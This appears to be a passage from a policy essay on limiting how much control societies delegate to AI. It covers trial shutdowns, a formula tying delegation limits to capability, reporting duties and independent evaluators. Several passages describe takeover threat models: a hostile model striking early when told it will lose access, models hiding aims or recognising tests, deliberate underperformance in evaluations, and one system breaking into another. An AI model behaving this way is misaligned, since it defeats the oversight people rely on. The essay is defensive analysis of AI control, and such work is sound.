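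Monitoring can easily miss AI companies' internal use of AI. A survey of customers, or even a full register of the AI systems that run a country's infrastructure, would not include agents that train the next model. The playbook's list of high-stakes contexts includes AI research, so a regulator who followed it would ask companies about this use, but would still depend on them to answer honestly.

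Dependence is the hardest thing to measure, because it may show only when people try to stop using the AI. A port's managers may believe that their staff could take over from AI at any time, then discover during a failure that the experienced crane operators retired three years ago. Trial shutdowns would reveal this earlier. If the port switched the AI off for a day and moved 30% of its usual cargo, the missing 70% would roughly measure how embedded the AI was. A day may be too short, since stocks and goodwill can hide problems that would appear after a week. Other systems can also take over the withdrawn work, as happened when OpenAI restricted its Astra models, so a report on Astra alone would have wrongly shown a large fall in delegation.

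Unlike deliberate underperformance in tests, most of these errors don't require an AI system to deceive anybody, but nearly all of them make delegation look smaller than it is. A government that combined a minimum estimate of capability with a minimum estimate of delegation would therefore underestimate the risk for two reasons.

### A limit that tightens as AI improves

Under a combined rule, the amount that people may delegate would shrink as AI systems became more capable. In the additive contest model, AI systems can take over when D exceeds 1/(1 + q). A safe limit has to be lower for two reasons. The measurements could be wrong, and capability may rise further before people can take anything back. Let k be a safety margin and g the factor by which q could grow between one reading and the end of a withdrawal. The limit is then

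D ≤ 1/(k × (1 + gq)).

Suppose that q is 4 and doubles every year, and that the government chooses k = 2. The government takes readings every three months, and operators need nine months to withdraw AI from whatever it runs. Capability could double in the year between a reading and the end of the withdrawal, so g = 2 and the limit is 1/(2 × 9), or 5.6% of decisive capacity. The crude threshold of 20% is almost four times as high. A year later, q is 8 and the limit is 2.9%.

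| Time from one reading to the end of a withdrawal | Limit when q = 4 | Limit when q = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| 1 year | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 years | 2.9% | 1.5% |

Operators who can withdraw delegation quickly are allowed to delegate more, so a power company would benefit from paying to keep its dispatchers in practice. Under a plain limit on delegation, that expense would only leave it with higher costs than its rivals.

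Most operators could follow the rule by turning down an upgrade, which is much easier than going back to human labour. Taking AI out of half of the places where it works every year would be extremely disruptive, but the limit falls because the models improve, and operators don't have to install the improved model. If all the operators in this example kept the system with q = 4, capability would not grow between readings, so g would be 1 and the limit would be 10%. Keeping the older systems might not be enough, though, because a more capable system elsewhere might break into them and use them.

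Announcing that a model will lose access could provoke a hostile one to act early. Applying the rule to new models before they get access also avoids this danger, because a model that has never controlled the grid has no opportunity to lose.

The formula also shows where limits on delegation stop being enough. Let a again be the share of decisive capacity that AI systems could take for themselves. The limit becomes

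D ≤ (1/(1 + gq) − a)/k.

If gq is 99 and a is 2%, the right-hand side is negative, so no amount of delegation is small enough to satisfy the combined rule, and the only way to obey it is not to run the system. At high capability, the rule therefore becomes a limit on capability.

A limit on total delegation isn't enough, because some roles matter far more than others. A government might rule out AI control of nuclear weapons however low the total. For other roles, it could set conditions that depend on how capable the model is. A model that performs about as well as skilled staff might operate a section of the grid with an engineer on duty. Its much more capable successor might be limited to giving advice for the first six months, while people tested it and compared its suggestions with what the staff would have done. The successor would start with less authority because its mistakes would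 be harder to spot and its hostility, if it had any, would be harder to survive.

Anthropic has adopted a small rule of this type for its own research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI laws and steps that the company is taking voluntarily. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait applies to the most capable model and to the most dangerous job inside the company, so it links delegation to capability. Two weeks is not long to look for hidden aims in a model that can recognise when it is being tested. After the wait, the model can presumably take over its predecessor's role, so the rule delays delegation without reducing it.

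### Who would have to report

A combined rule needs information that nobody now collects in one place. This is roughly what it would take.

| Who reports | What they report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Test results for every new model, including unreleased ones | Before the company first uses the model for its own work |
| AI companies | How much research AI does, and what its internal agents may do without approval | Monthly |
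| Operators of power, water, payments, communications and weapons | Which model holds which permissions, and how many planted mistakes reviewers caught | Every three months, and before each upgrade |
| The same operators | How much they could still do without AI | Twice a year, after a trial shutdown |
| Independent evaluators | Whether the companies' figures are right | Continuously, from inside the companies |

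A public authority would combine the reports and set the limits. Armed forces would have to report in secret, perhaps to a parliamentary committee, and their reports would be the hardest for anyone else to check.

The reports are monthly and quarterly because there might be little warning. In the breakthrough year, the alarm left three months of warning. With quarterly readings, all three months could pass before anyone saw the alarm, so the AI companies, where capability changes fastest, would report more often than a water company. If progress slowed to a doubling every two years, annual reports might be enough.

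Independent evaluators need better terms than they have usually had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but it did redact parts of METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving. When a company can veto a review, a reader who sees a favourable one can't easily tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

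*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles, which include required risk assessments, auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Kaplan's reply on perplexity also supports embedded evaluators. These evaluators could see internal delegation as well as test results, since both are inside the company. They couldn't see how customers use the model, so someone would still have to inspect the customers.

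### Cost, precision and competition

All this reporting would be expensive, and paperwork would be the smaller part of the expense. Trial shutdowns interrupt services, and keeping people in practice at work that AI does better means paying for staff who seem unnecessary. In a hospital, turning down an upgrade could lead to deaths. The best response is to apply the rule only where a sudden loss of control would help decide whether a takeover succeeded. A bakery that uses AI to write advertisements would be exempt. Even so, the rule would cover many critical operators, and AI may be most valuable to them.

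The formula is also less precise than it looks. In the worked example, the additive rule gives a limit of 5.6%, while Lanchester's square law, with the same safety margin, gives 13%. Nobody knows which is more accurate. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe tend to produce a very broad range, when a regulator wants a single threshold. They recommend wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". A government could follow that advice by sorting models and roles into a few broad classes instead of using percentages, which would lose little real information.

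Even broad classes need some agreement about what to measure, and neither capability nor delegation has an accepted scale. Companies can't yet compare their perplexity scores, and a share of decisive capacity has no natural unit. This matters less for warnings than for limits. Mowshowitz argues that perplexity scores would be useful at first even if nobody could compare them between companies, because most of the information is in the trend within each company. Trends in delegation could be useful too. A regulator may be unable to tell whether AI runs 4% or 8% of what matters in a country, but could notice that the number of substations with no human operator has doubled since last year.

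Companies can also game a fixed limit, unlike a trend. A company could split one agent with wide powers into ten with narrow ones, or stop training a model just before its test results would place it in a stricter class. Evaluators who know the company well might catch this, and a regulator could change the tests without notice.

Competition is the most serious difficulty. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Altman and Brockman say this hurt its competitive position. They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. Publishing measurements can also help competitors, and Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's perplexity figures give its rivals a clearer view of where it stands. Companies could avoid that by reporting to the authority in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the authority.

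Shared rules within one country might not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement.

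His argument applies more strongly to capability than to delegation. If one country refuses to build a superintelligence and another builds one, the first may lose everything anyway. But a country that keeps AI out of its power stations gets some protection whatever its neighbours do, at least against systems that need that access. Its economy would grow more slowly, and its generals would worry about an enemy whose AI could give orders faster than their officers. But it could start without waiting for a treaty, and a country that already knew what it had delegated could make specific offers when negotiations began.
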